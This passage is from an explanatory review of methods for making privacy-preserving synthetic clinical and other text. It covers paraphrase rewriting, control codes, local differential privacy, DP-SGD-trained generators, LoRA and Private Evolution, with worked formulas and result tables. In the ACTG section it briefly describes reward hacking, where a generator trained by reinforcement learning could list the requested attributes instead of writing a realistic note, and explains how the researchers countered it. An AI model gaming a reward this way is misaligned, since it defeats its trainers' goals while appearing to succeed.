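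Zhao and colleagues compared training a downstream model for one pass on each of five independent rewrites of the records with training it for five passes on a single rewrite. The results were nearly the same, and the single rewrite did slightly better overall. This evidence gives no reason to generate five rewrites, which takes five times as much computation, even though varied paraphrases might be expected to teach the model a record's content without fixing any particular wording.

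The researchers also asked a language model, GPT-5.6-sol, to compare each rewrite with its original and score it for privacy and quality. Across the rewriters from OpenAI's GPT series, the privacy scores agreed closely with measured resistance to leaks, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would be perfect agreement). Rewrites with higher quality scores tended to produce less capable models, with a correlation of −0.64. An institution could use such scores to screen for privacy problems, but it would still have to train a model on the rewritten records to find out how useful they are.

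### Limits of the comparison

The privacy measures apply to someone querying the downstream model, not to someone reading the synthetic copy. In one sample record, GPT-5.5's plain paraphrase kept the patient's name, street address, social security number and made-up drug, which anyone who obtained the copy could read. The test may also overstate how well the downstream model protects the records. The researchers prompted the model with the original record's wording, although it had trained on a paraphrase, and a prompt closer to the paraphrase might have extracted more.

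All Synthea records, including the test records, follow the same template, which affects the capability results. A rewriter that turns lists into flowing sentences makes the model worse at the test, even if it preserves every medical fact. In the sample records, the privacy-aware versions stay closer to the template than the plain paraphrases do. This could explain part of their advantage, and why a judge's assessment of quality was such a poor guide to capability. Zhao and colleagues raise a similar concern about the summary-based versions, which they generated with examples of the format.

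A made-up drug name is also easier to spot than most identifying details. "Mabsartinib" looks odd by itself, whereas "teacher", "divorce" and "village" are ordinary words that identify someone only in combination. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a strong rewriter removes strange words, but much weaker evidence that it would disguise a recognisable life story.

One-to-one rewriting also has no formal privacy guarantee, even when it does well in tests. Plain paraphrase will almost certainly produce a copy that mentions the schoolteacher if her note is in the corpus, while the chance is close to zero if it isn't. No useful ε allows a difference that large. The privacy-aware instruction makes a mention less likely when the note is in the corpus, but by an unknown amount that depends on the model, the prompt and the note.

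### When the rewrite changes the medicine

Replacing a rare detail in a medical record protects the patient but may also change the medical content. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, a patient with high blood pressure and tooth decay takes Mabsartinib. The privacy-aware version replaces the drug with imatinib, a leukaemia drug, although nothing in the record suggests that the patient has cancer.

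The researchers also traced one longer canary record through every method. GPT-5.5 replaced the patient's heart bypass operation with a less invasive procedure to open the arteries, and changed her age from 29 to 42. The smaller Qwen rewriter changed a normal pregnancy to an ectopic one, blocked heart arteries to a heart rhythm disorder, and an intrauterine contraceptive to an oral one. When it summarised the record and then expanded the summary, the result included lung cancer and end-stage kidney disease.

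The capability measures are poorly suited to catching such errors because they score how well a model predicts typical records, which a few false links between rare conditions and treatments barely affect. The made-up drugs also have no medical use, so the models lost no medical knowledge when the drugs were removed. In a real specialist clinic, the rare drugs may be what the downstream model needs to learn about.

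The rewriter sees only one record, so it has no access to a fact's support count, the number of independent private records that contain it. At a clinic for inherited diseases, 300 patients might take migalastat, or only one. The rewriter receives the same instruction in both cases, and its output can depend only on how unusual the drug seems in general.

A hospital could first count how often such facts appear in its records, then give the rewriter a list of common ones to keep. This would preserve more medical detail, but a combination of common facts can still identify someone. The list would also depend on the private records, so the hospital would need to add noise when making it to get a formal privacy guarantee.

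### Controlling the identifiers

Zhao and Field add structure by collecting a document's names, places, dates and other identifiers into a list, which they call a control code. A language model learns how such lists correspond to documents. Zhao and Field then give the model a list of invented identifiers, and it writes a new document around them.

The method has two versions. In the prompting version, the model sees three real documents with their control codes, followed by an invented code. An optional safeguard blocks it from generating any token that appears in the three real codes. In the fine-tuning version, the model trains on the whole corpus of codes and documents. One part of the training objective keeps the model close to its original predictions on ordinary words, and another part pushes it away from them on private words.

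As the paper's formula is written, that push raises the probability of the real private word, which seems to work against privacy. It makes sense only if the model learns to copy names from its control code, so that an invented code later produces invented names. Any name the model memorises independently of the code can still leak.

The experiments used a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 1,014 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and a large collection of American hospital notes. The table gives the results for the court cases when human experts had marked the identifiers. ROUGE-L, the copying score, measures overlap with the source text, and MAUVE measures how closely the model's output resembles real cases as a collection. Both range from 0 to 1. The perplexity figures come from models trained on each synthetic copy and tested on real cases, and lower is better.

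| Method | Outputs containing a real identifier | Copying score | Perplexity | MAUVE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting without control codes | 50% | 0.43 | 11.7 | 0.78 |
| Prompting with codes | 3.3% | 0.31 | 11.8 | 0.78 |
| Prompting with codes and blocking | 0% | 0.36 | 12.0 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning with codes and the special objective | 2.6% | 0.10 | 10.2 | 0.83 |
| DP-SGD, ε = 8 | 1.6% | 0.13 | 12.8 | 0.70 |

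Blocking removed almost all the marked identifiers, but the outputs still copied a good deal of other text from the three real documents. Fine-tuning left in a few identifiers but copied much less of the other text. A court or hospital worried that someone's story could be recognised might reasonably prefer fine-tuning, even though it leaks more names.

The comparison is less favourable when a tool has to find the identifiers, as it usually would in practice. Perplexity for the fine-tuned version rose to 11.7, still better than DP-SGD. The prompting version with blocking reached 14.2, worse than DP-SGD, probably because the tool mistook ordinary words for names and the model then couldn't use them.

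On the hospital notes, 4.8% of outputs from the fine-tuned version contained a listed identifier, compared with 1.2% for prompting with blocking. These notes had already been de-identified, so the identifiers were placeholders rather than patients' names. Zhao and Field reported perplexity and MAUVE only for the court cases, so their results do not show whether the method preserves clinical knowledge. The control code does not include the clinical facts, and the method does not check whether they are correct or whether they identify someone.

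### Private seeds and a partial guarantee

Ma and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Private Seeds, Public LLMs*, try to combine one-to-one rewriting with differential privacy. Their method, RPSG, works as follows:

1. A program masks obvious identifiers in a private record, called the seed.
2. A summarising model writes several short abstracts of the seed, and RPSG keeps the five that best match its meaning and emotional tone.
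3. RPSG scores each abstract from 0 to 1 for similarity to the seed, adds random noise to the scores, and keeps the abstract with the highest noisy score.
4. A larger language model expands that abstract into a realistic text and then rephrases it.
5. RPSG discards the texts most similar to the seeds and those that a test model finds easiest to predict, then masks the rest again.

The formal guarantee covers only the choice in step 3. All five abstracts come from the private record, so replacing that record with another would produce five different abstracts. If all five mention the divorce, RPSG will choose one that mentions it, however much noise it adds to the scores. Step 5 also compares the synthetic texts with the private seeds, so it does not count as post-processing. The ε that Ma and Rajtmajer report is therefore not a privacy budget for the synthetic copy.

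Their results fit this reading. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 4.8 on scores that range from 0 to 1, so the choice of abstract is almost random, but any of the five candidates would still summarise the private record. With GPT-2 as the generator and Reddit posts about poverty as the private corpus, models trained on the synthetic text predicted 35.5% of next words correctly at ε = 4, 36.0% at ε = 2 and 35.5% at ε = 1. Models trained on text from a DP-SGD generator predicted about 5% correctly. The comparison is unfair to DP-SGD, whose guarantee covers everything the generator learns from the private records.

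RPSG is better judged as a rewriting method without a formal guarantee. Ma and Rajtmajer compared it on the Reddit posts with RUPTA, which repeatedly revises each text until it passes checks for privacy and usefulness. RUPTA's text was more useful, with next-word accuracy of 37.0% against 33.2% for RPSG. But one membership-inference attack scored 78% against RUPTA and 54% against RPSG, where 50% is no better than guessing. RPSG reduces each post to a short abstract, which probably removes some details that an attacker could match and some that a model could learn from.

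Ma and Rajtmajer tested only one specialised corpus, medical research abstracts from PubMed, and only at ε = ∞. RPSG's next-word accuracy was close to that of AUG-PE, a form of Private Evolution, which uses private records to help choose among texts written by a public model. With GPT-4o-mini, RPSG scored 36.1% and AUG-PE 35.8%. As a collection, RPSG's text resembled the real abstracts much more closely than AUG-PE's did, with MAUVE scores of 0.72 to 0.87 against 0.03 to 0.32.

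These figures are encouraging for style, but the final synthetic collections contained only 124 to 1,125 abstracts. The originals had also been public since August 2023, so some of the language models may have been trained on them. Unpublished hospital notes would be a harder test.

### Adding noise to each document

Local differential privacy offers a real guarantee for rewriting one text at a time. A rewriting method M satisfies it if, for any two texts x and y and any output z,

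Pr[M(x) = z] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(y) = z]

Some versions also allow a small δ. The ordinary definition compares two corpora that differ by one record, whereas this one compares two records that may have nothing in common, such as the schoolteacher's note and a report on a bone tumour. At ε = 1, neither record can be more than 2.7 times as likely as the other to produce a given rewrite, so the rewrite can reveal very little about which one was the source. In return, the rewriting can happen on the patient's own device, and the guarantee then holds even against the company or hospital that receives the result.

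A simple count shows how much this costs. Suppose a hospital wants to know how many of its 10,000 patients take a certain drug, at ε = 1. If it can count the real records and add noise once to the total, a standard method has a typical error of about √2/ε, or 1.4 patients. If each patient must randomise a yes-or-no answer before sending it, the typical error is

√n · e^(ε/2) / (e^ε − 1) = 100 × 0.96 = 96 patients

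In the first case, adding noise once is enough to hide any individual among 10,000. In the second, each person's answer needs enough noise to hide that person without relying on the other answers, and the errors from all this noise add up.

A note contains far more than one yes-or-no answer. Consider a method that randomises each word separately, using a vocabulary of V words, and let a be the average chance that a word comes out unchanged. Under the definition, every other word must turn into that same word with a probability of at least a·e^(−ε), on average. Since the probabilities across all V inputs average out to a total of 1 for each output word,

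a + (V − 1) · a · e^(−ε) ≤ 1

and so a ≤ e^ε / (e^ε + V − 1). With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, keeping even half of the words requires ε = 10.8 for each one. For a 200-word note that adds up to about 2,160. If the whole note has a budget of 10, each word gets 0.05 and survives about once in 48,000 attempts.

Methods that work on sentences or whole documents avoid this calculation, but they still have to make unrelated texts hard to tell apart. In *Beyond Theoretical Bounds*, Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues (2026) applied six methods to a short review whose writer asked that no name or email address be shared. At ε = 10, most of the outputs were gibberish, and one was empty. At ε = 1,000, one method reproduced the review almost word for word, while others still produced unrelated text. They also tested how easily an attacker could pick the original out of a set of candidates, and found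 large differences between methods with the same stated ε, so a buyer cannot compare two such products by ε alone.

*Leveraging Semantic Triples for Private Document Generation with Local Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes, 2025) describes a method, DP-ST, that produces more readable text by weakening the privacy guarantee. DP-ST breaks a document into short statements with a subject, a verb and an object. It replaces each one with a statement chosen at random, favouring close matches, from a database of 13.4 million taken from public web pages. A language model then joins the replacements into a new document. This step needs no further privacy budget because it uses only the randomised statements.

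The weaker guarantee applies only within groups of related statements, which average 67 to 268 statements each, depending on the settings. An attacker may still learn which group a private statement belonged to, and therefore roughly what it was about. For a patient with a rare disease, that may be the information that most needs to stay private. DP-ST also takes all its replacement statements from the public web, so its output cannot include a treatment result that appears only in the hospital's records. Meisenbacher and colleagues tested it on news, fiction, customer reviews and posts about mental health, where the main risk was that someone would identify the writer or the writer's gender. They did not test whether it preserves the facts in a clinical or legal record.

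## Training a generator with differential privacy

A hospital can train one generator on its whole corpus with DP-SGD, then publish new notes sampled from it. This avoids most of the noise that local differential privacy requires. Liu and colleagues call this a common way to make private synthetic text but found that it generally fails to pass on new facts. In their comparison with rewriting, Zhao and colleagues instead used DP-SGD to train the downstream model directly.

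### The recipe

Yue, Inan and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic Text Generation with Differential Privacy*, showed that this works with versions of GPT-2. Kurakin, Ponomareva and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing large-language models to generate private synthetic text*, refined the method with a model of eight billion parameters. The recipe has six steps:

1. Choose a pretrained generator that has not seen the private records.
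2. Put a label or short description, called a control code, in front of each record.
3. Fine-tune the generator on these records with DP-SGD.
4. Give the generator control codes and sample new records.
5. Remove bad samples without consulting the private records.
6. Train the downstream model on the rest and test it on real records.

The first step matters because the privacy guarantee covers only the fine-tuning. If the generator was pretrained on the same records, it may have memorised them with no noise added. Kurakin and colleagues found that this had probably happened in earlier research. GPT-2's training data drew on 183,080 pages from the film site IMDB and 36,188 from the review site Yelp, and researchers had then used GPT-2 to make "private" copies of IMDB and Yelp reviews. To avoid this problem, Kurakin and colleagues pretrained their own model on about 400 billion tokens, after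 removing every passage of 50 or more tokens that also appeared in their test corpora. A hospital's notes are unlikely to be on the web, but a model that a supplier has already fine-tuned on those notes would be unsuitable for the same reason.

Control codes let the hospital decide what the generator writes about. Yue and colleagues used codes such as "Business Type: Bar | Review Stars: 5.0", and a hospital might use the department and the main diagnosis. Suppose the first k tokens of a training example are the code and the remaining tokens, up to number n, are the record. Kurakin and colleagues train the generator to minimise

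loss = −Σ log P(zᵢ | z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁), summed from i = k + 1 to n

where zᵢ is the i-th token. The sum leaves out the code, so the generator learns to write a record that fits the code but not to predict the code itself. Ordinary training includes those tokens, and Kurakin and colleagues think the added noise then interferes with the generator's response to codes. They suspect that this is why earlier researchers had to add special training objectives to make their generators follow labels.

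The share of records under each code is also private information. Yue and colleagues used the exact shares for simplicity, but pointed out that adding noise to protect them would have little downside.

### One step of DP-SGD

A gradient lists how much the loss would change if each of the model's parameters increased slightly. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of records and moves the parameters in the opposite direction. DP-SGD adds two operations. It first shortens any gradient gᵢ whose length exceeds a limit C, known as the clipping norm:

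clipped gᵢ = gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖ / C)

It then sums the clipped gradients, adds random noise with standard deviation σC to every parameter's total, and divides by the batch size B:

new parameters = old parameters − η · (sum of clipped gradients + noise) / B

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

Take a model with two parameters, a batch of four records, C = 1 and σ = 2.

| Record | Gradient | Length | Clipped gradient |
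| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 2 | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, −0.4) |
| 3 | (0, 2) | 2 | (0, 1) |
| 4 | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0) |
| Sum | | | (1.5, 1.4) |

Suppose the random noise is (−1.1, 2.6). The noisy sum is then (0.4, 4.0), and dividing by four gives (0.1, 1.0). With η = 0.1, the parameters change by −0.01 and −0.1. Without noise, the average would have been (0.375, 0.35), so this step is mostly noise.

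If the batch instead has 4,000 records with the same average gradient, the sum is (1,500, 1,400) and the noise is no larger than before. The noisy average is (0.3747, 0.3507), almost equal to the average without noise, (0.375, 0.35). The noise still hides each individual, because removing record 1 changes the sum by at most 1, half the standard deviation of the noise. Without clipping, removing it would have changed the sum by 5.

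The privacy unit also depends on which gradients are clipped. Kurakin and colleagues clipped the gradient of each review, up to 512 tokens long. A hospital that splits a long note into pieces and clips each piece's gradient separately protects only individual pieces. To protect patients, it must sample patients instead of notes and clip each patient's combined gradient.

### How the steps add up to ε

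Every step reveals a little about the records in its batch. The total depends on the number of steps T, the noise level σ and the sampling rate q, which is the chance that a given record enters a given batch. Adding up an ε for each step would exaggerate the total, so researchers usually measure the loss on a different scale first. One such scale is Rényi differential privacy, which Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DP-SelFT*, describe as the usual tool for training runs. Let P be the distribution of outputs with a record and Q the distribution without it. For any number α above 1, the Rényi divergence is

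D(P, Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E[(P(x)/Q(x))^α], with x drawn from Q

For one noisy sum that includes every record, this comes to α/(2σ²). If each record has only a small chance q of being in the batch, it falls to about q²α/(2σ²), because an attacker cannot tell which steps used the record. These losses add up across steps, so the total is αρ, where ρ = q²T/(2σ²). Converting back to the usual definition gives

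ε = αρ + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1)

This holds for every α, so we can choose the one that gives the smallest ε. That is α = 1 + √(ln(1/δ)/ρ), and the result is

ε ≈ ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)) = q²T/(2σ²) + (q/σ) · √(2T ln(1/δ))

The approximation works when q is small and σ is well above 1. Real projects use software that calculates the figure more exactly, but the formula shows how each choice affects it. The table applies the formula to a hospital that trains on 100,000 notes in batches of 1,000, with δ = 10^-6.

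| Plan | q | T | σ | ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 passes through the notes | 1% | 2,000 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Twice the noise | 1% | 2,000 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Four times as many steps | 1% | 8,000 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Only 10,000 notes, still 20 passes | 10% | 200 | 2 | 4.0 |

Longer training weakens privacy fairly slowly, since quadrupling the number of steps only doubles ε. With a tenth of the notes, the hospital would need much more noise, raising σ from 2 to about 6.3, to get back to ε = 1.2.

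Published values of ε often don't account for everything done with the private records. Kurakin and colleagues state that their values cover a single training run, not the trial runs they used to choose settings. Their calculation also assumed that each batch was a fresh random sample, but their program shuffled the records and went through them in order. Yue and colleagues kept the version of the model that did best on held-out reviews, which were also real records.

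### The first results

Yue and colleagues used 1.9 million Yelp reviews as their private corpus and generated 100,000 synthetic reviews at ε = 4. A classifier trained on the real reviews predicted the star rating correctly 73.3% of the time. Classifiers trained on synthetic reviews from the largest GPT-2 model they used reached 70.9% without privacy protection and 69.4% with it. Training the classifier directly on the real reviews with DP-SGD gave 70.1%, so using private synthetic reviews instead lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points.

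Yue and colleagues also tested their method on a million pieces of customer feedback on Microsoft products. On an attribute with 45 possible values, accuracy fell from 71.6% with real data to 55.8% with synthetic data, and to 53.6% when the generator was trained with differential privacy. Most of the loss came from the synthesis rather than from the noise added for privacy. They attribute the loss to the large number of values and the smaller corpus, which left fewer examples of each value.

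Another early experiment suggested that the noise suppresses unusual content. The researchers added differently worded reviews that praised Van Gogh paintings in a restaurant. With 1,000 of them among the 1.9 million reviews, the paintings appeared in only 10 of the private generator's synthetic reviews, compared with 3,678 from the generator without privacy. With 100, they appeared in none of the private generator's reviews.

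Kurakin and colleagues tested three ways of training the generator under a stricter budget, ε = 1. The table shows the accuracy of a small pretrained classifier, BERT, on real test data.

| | IMDB film reviews | Yelp reviews | AG News |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Records for training | 22,500 | 504,000 | 108,000 |
| Real records, no privacy | 93.7% | 97.6% | 93.7% |
| Real records, DP-SGD on the classifier | 88.6% | 94.3% | 89.8% |
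| Synthetic, all parameters trained | 79.1% | 84.1% | 65.7% |
| Synthetic, prompt tuning | 88.1% | 94.1% | 83.9% |
| Synthetic, LoRA | 90.0% | 95.5% | 89.4% |

On two of the three corpora, classifiers trained on the best synthetic data outperformed those trained directly on the private records with differential privacy. They can do so because the large generator adds knowledge from its public pretraining that the small classifier lacks. But sorting reviews into positive and negative, and news stories into four subjects, needs no specialised knowledge, so the results do not show that the method can transfer such knowledge to the synthetic data.

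### How much of the model to train

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the model's weight matrices and adds to each one the product of two much thinner matrices. Only the thinner matrices are trained. With a typical LoRA setting, Kurakin and colleagues trained 20 million parameters instead of eight billion. Prompt tuning trains only a small block of parameters placed in front of the input, about 41,000 in their model.

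DP-SGD adds noise to every trainable parameter. For d parameters, the noise vector has a typical length of √d · σC, which is about 89,000σC for eight billion parameters and 4,500σC for 20 million. Each record's clipped gradient has a length of at most C in either case. Sha and colleagues derived an upper limit on the loss after one step, with a noise term that grows in proportion to d. Another term accounts for the drawback of training fewer parameters, which is that the model can use only the part of the gradient for those parameters.

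LoRA is not always better than full training. Tan, Xu and colleagues (*Synthesizing Privacy-Preserving Text Data via Finetuning without Finetuning Billion-Scale LLMs*, 2025) used a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 to generate synthetic medical abstracts at ε = 1. A small model trained on these abstracts predicted 36.8% of next words correctly when the generator was fully trained and 34.9% when it was trained with LoRA. Sha and colleagues also found full training better for a 350-million-parameter model at every privacy budget they tried. With a different model, LoRA was worse at ε = 1 but better at ε = 10. A hospital would do well to compare the two methods on public text that resembles its notes, because every trial on the real notes uses some of the privacy budget.

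### Batches, clipping and sampling

Guides to DP-SGD recommend large batches, and the formula for ε helps to show when they matter. Ignoring its smaller term and writing q as B/n, where n is the number of records, the noise in the average gradient is

σC/B ≈ C · √(2T ln(1/δ)) / (nε)

The formula does not include the batch size because doubling the batch also doubles each record's chance of being in it, so the hospital has to double σ to keep the same ε. But the formula is inaccurate for small batches, because σ cannot fall much below 1 without a sharp rise in ε. In the example of 100,000 notes, a batch of 32 would still need a σ of roughly 0.6, and its average would be nearly ten times as noisy as that of a batch of 1,000.

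Kurakin and colleagues' tests fit this pattern. With prompt tuning on the film reviews at ε = 1, increasing the batch size from 1,024 to 4,096 improved the classifier's accuracy only from 85.5% to 86.0%. Taking four times as many steps raised it to 87.8%, even though each step then needed more noise.

The clipping norm C has no effect on ε because the noise grows with C. If C is too small, clipping distorts most of the gradients, and if it is too large, the noise is too strong relative to the gradients. Kurakin and colleagues recommend averaging the loss over a record's tokens before clipping, after which a norm of 1 or 3 usually works. Without averaging, they needed a norm of about 2,000 for the Yelp reviews, and the fine-tuned model's accuracy was 29% instead of 43%. The learning rate needs more careful tuning. In one of their tests, reducing it to a third of the best value cut the downstream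 classifier's accuracy from 85.5% to 69.1%, while roughly tripling the best value made training fail.

The sampling temperature t can be chosen after the generator is trained, without affecting privacy. If the model gives a token the score u, the token's probability is proportional to e^(u/t), so a higher temperature makes rare tokens more likely. Kurakin and colleagues found that t = 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, was a good default. Lowering t to 0.6 reduced BERT's accuracy on the film reviews from 85.3% to 80.7%, probably because the generated texts became too alike. Raising t to 1.4 reduced BERT's accuracy only to 84.1%, but the accuracy of a simpler classifier with no pretraining fell from 84.2% to 60.0%.

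The other choice is how many records to sample. Generating six synthetic film reviews for each real one, instead of just one, raised BERT's accuracy from 87.2% to 88.7% and the simpler classifier's from 83.2% to 85.8%. Extra samples require only more computing time, so it makes sense to keep sampling until the downstream model stops improving.

### Filtering the output

Staff can delete synthetic notes that are too short, repeat one another or contradict their control codes, as long as they judge this from the synthetic text alone. Deleting notes that closely resemble real ones breaks the formal guarantee, even though it may seem to make the copy safer, because it requires checking the private records again.

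Suppose that if the schoolteacher's record is not in the corpus, there is a 10% chance that the synthetic copy contains a note very like hers. If her record is in the corpus, the filter reduces the chance to zero. Let S be the set of copies that contain such a note. The definition of differential privacy then requires

0.1 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ

No ε satisfies this unless δ is at least 0.1. Anyone who found such a note in the published copy would be certain that she had not been a patient.

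A filter can draw on the private records if it uses some of the privacy budget. Sha and colleagues matched each private record to the most similar text in a pool of candidates and counted the matches for each text. One record can change only one count, and only by 1, so they could hide its effect by adding noise to the counts. They then kept the texts with the highest counts. This step used ε = 0.3 out of a total between 1 and 10.

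Synthetic data can also replace the real records when choosing settings for the downstream model. Kurakin and colleagues trained BERT with many settings on film reviews generated by a LoRA-tuned model at ε = 1, then ranked the settings by accuracy on held-out synthetic reviews. This ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with the ranking from real test reviews.

### A small generator with a list of topics

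Tan and colleagues' method, CTCL, reduces the computing needed by moving most of the learning to public text. Its generator has only 140 million parameters. Before training on any private records, it learns to turn descriptions into documents from 430 million pairs, each containing a web document and a short description that a larger public model wrote.

CTCL also has a list of about 1,300 topics derived from Wikipedia, each with ten keywords. A hospital using it would assign every note to the closest topic, count the notes in each and add noise to the counts. It would then fine-tune the generator with DP-SGD on pairs of keywords and notes, and generate notes for each topic in proportion to the noisy counts.

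This division of labour helps most when privacy is strict. On medical abstracts from PubMed at ε = 1, a small model trained on CTCL's output predicted 34.5% of next words correctly, compared with 26.8% for one trained on text from an ordinary GPT-2 of similar size. Training on text from the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 gave a higher accuracy of 36.8%.

Tan and colleagues also measured the contribution of each part by the downstream model's perplexity, where lower is better.

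| Generator | No privacy | ε = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small model alone | 63.1 | 572.9 |
| With keywords | 49.3 | 291.6 |
| With keywords and public training on descriptions | 48.4 | 125.6 |

Training on public text made almost no difference without noise, but it more than halved the perplexity at ε = 1, because it left the generator less to learn through noise.

The topic list works poorly for small or unusual collections. Tan and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each count. In a corpus of 2,553 reports, the size of the German tumour collection that Szep and colleagues used, most of the 1,300 topics would have no reports, and the noise would make about half of those counts positive. If the hospital set negative counts to zero, the noise would add around 5,000 reports that do not exist, mostly on irrelevant subjects. Hu, McKenna and colleagues identified this problem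 in *ACTG-ARL* (2025) and added that general topics may fit a private field badly.

### Richer descriptions and reinforcement learning

*Beyond billion-parameter burdens* (Wu, 2025) suggested using descriptions like CTCL's with larger generators. Hu and colleagues did so with a one-billion-parameter model. They tested it on 29,000 abstracts from the biology archive bioRxiv and 240,000 published descriptions of patients.

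ACTG describes each text with a table of attributes designed for the corpus, rather than with a general topic. For clinical notes, the columns might be age group, affected organ and outcome, each with a fixed set of options. The method divides the privacy budget in two. One part goes to AIM, an established program that takes noisy counts of selected combinations of attributes and generates artificial rows to match. The other is used for DP-SGD training of a generator that turns a row into a text. After training, ACTG makes new rows and writes a text for each.

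Attribute tables worked better than one- or two-sentence summaries, and both worked much better than CTCL's topics. The complete method improved on earlier ones by 20% in MAUVE and by 50% in matching the real mix of attributes.

A language model has to read every private text to fill in the table. Hu and colleagues used Gemini, which runs on Google's servers, but they got similar results with an open 32-billion-parameter model that a hospital could run itself.

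DP-SGD also made the generator worse at following instructions. Given a row for an elderly patient with kidney disease, it might write about someone else. Hu and colleagues corrected this with reinforcement learning, in which the generator produces texts and receives a reward when they match the requested attributes. Used alone, reinforcement learning encourages reward hacking, in which the generator scores well without doing what its trainers want. It might list the requested attributes instead of writing a realistic note. To prevent this, they also trained the generator on the best of several texts it wrote for each request, which kept its style close to the private corpus. Training on the generator's own output in this way uses no more of the privacy budget.

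### Training selected layers

LoRA limits the form of the changes to a model, while Sha and colleagues' DP-SelFT limits where they occur. It trains some of the model's layers and freezes the others. Choosing the layers with the private records would use up budget, so DP-SelFT makes the choice with a small synthetic dataset:

1. A commercial model writes candidate texts from a general prompt, such as a request for a film review, without seeing any private data.
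2. The private records choose and label some of the candidates through the noisy vote that costs ε = 0.3.
3. DP-SelFT trains different sets of layers on these texts, and disturbs each update with the most harmful change of the same size as the expected noise.
4. It picks the set that still performs best and trains those layers on the private records with DP-SGD's clipping and noise.

The disturbance in the third step was essential, because a layer can be useful for a task and still be a bad choice if noise easily damages it. On a test of logical inference at ε = 1, choosing layers by their performance in undisturbed training gave 67.0% accuracy, while choosing them by their performance under the worst disturbance gave 77.0%. Training the whole model gave 76.3%.

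Sha and colleagues found modest overall gains. Across four tasks at ε = 1, one model's average accuracy was 74.5%, compared with 73.5% with the best alternative. They tested classifiers trained on 1,024 records rather than generators, so the benefit for synthetic text is still unknown. Writing a clinical note may depend on more of the model than choosing between a few labels does.

### Records at several institutions

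A rare disease may have too few patients at any one hospital for private training to work. Federated learning lets several institutions train a shared model by exchanging only model updates, so their records stay where they are. But many hospitals lack the computers to train a language model. In *Resource-Adaptive Federated Text Generation with Differential Privacy*, Wang, Gounley and Hanson (2026) give these hospitals a task that needs less computing power.

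Institutions with enough computing power train the generator with DP-SGD. All institutions send noisy counts of their records under each control code, and a central server generates texts in those proportions. The institutions without enough computing power then compare these texts with their own records and cast noisy votes for the closest texts. The server uses the votes to choose which texts to keep.

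The researchers simulated 20 institutions with 2,250 PubMed abstracts each. The table shows how well a classifier trained on the synthetic text generated at ε = 8 recognised abstracts about chemicals and drugs.

| Institutions that train the generator | Before voting | After voting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64.6% (no private data used) | 64.6% |
| 1 of 20 | 62.2% | 80.3% |
| 8 of 20 | 64.0% | 84.3% |

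Private training and voting on the generated texts improved on the original public model only when combined, presumably because voting can pick out good medical abstracts only if the generator writes some. Adding more institutions to the training helped little before the vote. Each institution adds enough noise to hide a record among its own 2,250 records, so together they do not get the full benefit of a corpus of 45,000.

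Voting helped less when the institutions that trained the generator had no records on the subject being tested. When two institutions whose abstracts covered only people and healthcare trained it, accuracy on chemicals and drugs rose from 50.3% to 56.6% after the vote. The privacy guarantee applies to individual records rather than to patients.

### What it costs

DP-SGD takes more memory and time than ordinary fine-tuning because it calculates and clips a separate gradient for every record. It also needs larger batches and more passes through the data. Yue and colleagues trained their models without privacy for five passes in batches of 32, and with privacy for 20 to 50 passes in batches of 4,096, using 16 GPUs. Tan and colleagues' private runs took 2,000 steps with batches of the same size, so each run calculated about eight million gradients.

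LoRA saves less computation than one might expect from its small number of trainable parameters, because training still has to run backwards through the whole model. CTCL's small generator reduces the computation each hospital has to do. Training it on public data took about 24 hours on 256 of Google's specialised processor cores, but this only has to be done once for all users.

None of these studies sets a minimum corpus size. Kurakin and colleagues' smallest corpus had 22,500 film reviews and Hu and colleagues' had 29,000 biology abstracts, both far more records than many specialist clinics have. The formula for the noise in the average gradient gives a rough idea of the effect of a smaller corpus. The noise depends on the number of records multiplied by ε, so halving the corpus does about as much harm as halving ε. A clinic with 2,553 reports would need an ε of about 11 to train for the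 same number of steps with no more noise than Hu and colleagues had with 29,000 abstracts at ε = 1.

The total number of records can also be misleading if the corpus has many small groups. Yue and colleagues found that strict privacy did the most harm to the control codes with the fewest records. A hospital with 100,000 notes may therefore have enough for its general wards but not for a clinic that contributes only 300.

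## Generating without training on the private records

A hospital that lacks the resources for DP-SGD, or has too few records for it, can leave a public model unchanged and use its private records only to influence what the model generates. The records can help select the best of many finished texts, choose each word during generation, or produce a noisy numerical summary that steers the model.

### Private Evolution

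Private Evolution uses the private records to select among finished texts. It began as a method for images, and Xie, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2*, adapted it to text under the name AUG-PE. A hospital would use it as follows:

1. A public model writes a pool of candidate notes from a prompt that contains no private information.
2. An embedding model turns every candidate and every private note into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
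3. Each private note counts as one vote for the candidate closest to it.
4. The hospital adds random noise to every candidate's total and keeps the candidates with the highest noisy totals.
5. The public model writes variations of these winners, either by paraphrasing them or by filling in blanks.
6. The winners and their variations form the next pool, and the vote repeats.

The winners of the last round become the synthetic copy. For medical abstracts from PubMed, Xie and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 8,000 candidates. In each of ten rounds, they kept 2,000 winners and requested three variations of each. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, adds that the first pool can also consist of public documents that resemble the private ones.

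The hospital can run the embedding model and count the votes on its own machines. The public model receives only texts that it generated, so the hospital can use a commercial model without sending it any notes.

Suppose 400 private notes describe high blood pressure and eight describe Fabry disease. Each condition has one matching candidate, which gets all the votes from that condition's notes, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10.

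| Candidate | True votes | Noisy total, 95% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High blood pressure | 400 | 380 to 420 |
| Fabry disease | 8 | −12 to 28 |
| A condition nobody has | 0 | −20 to 20 |

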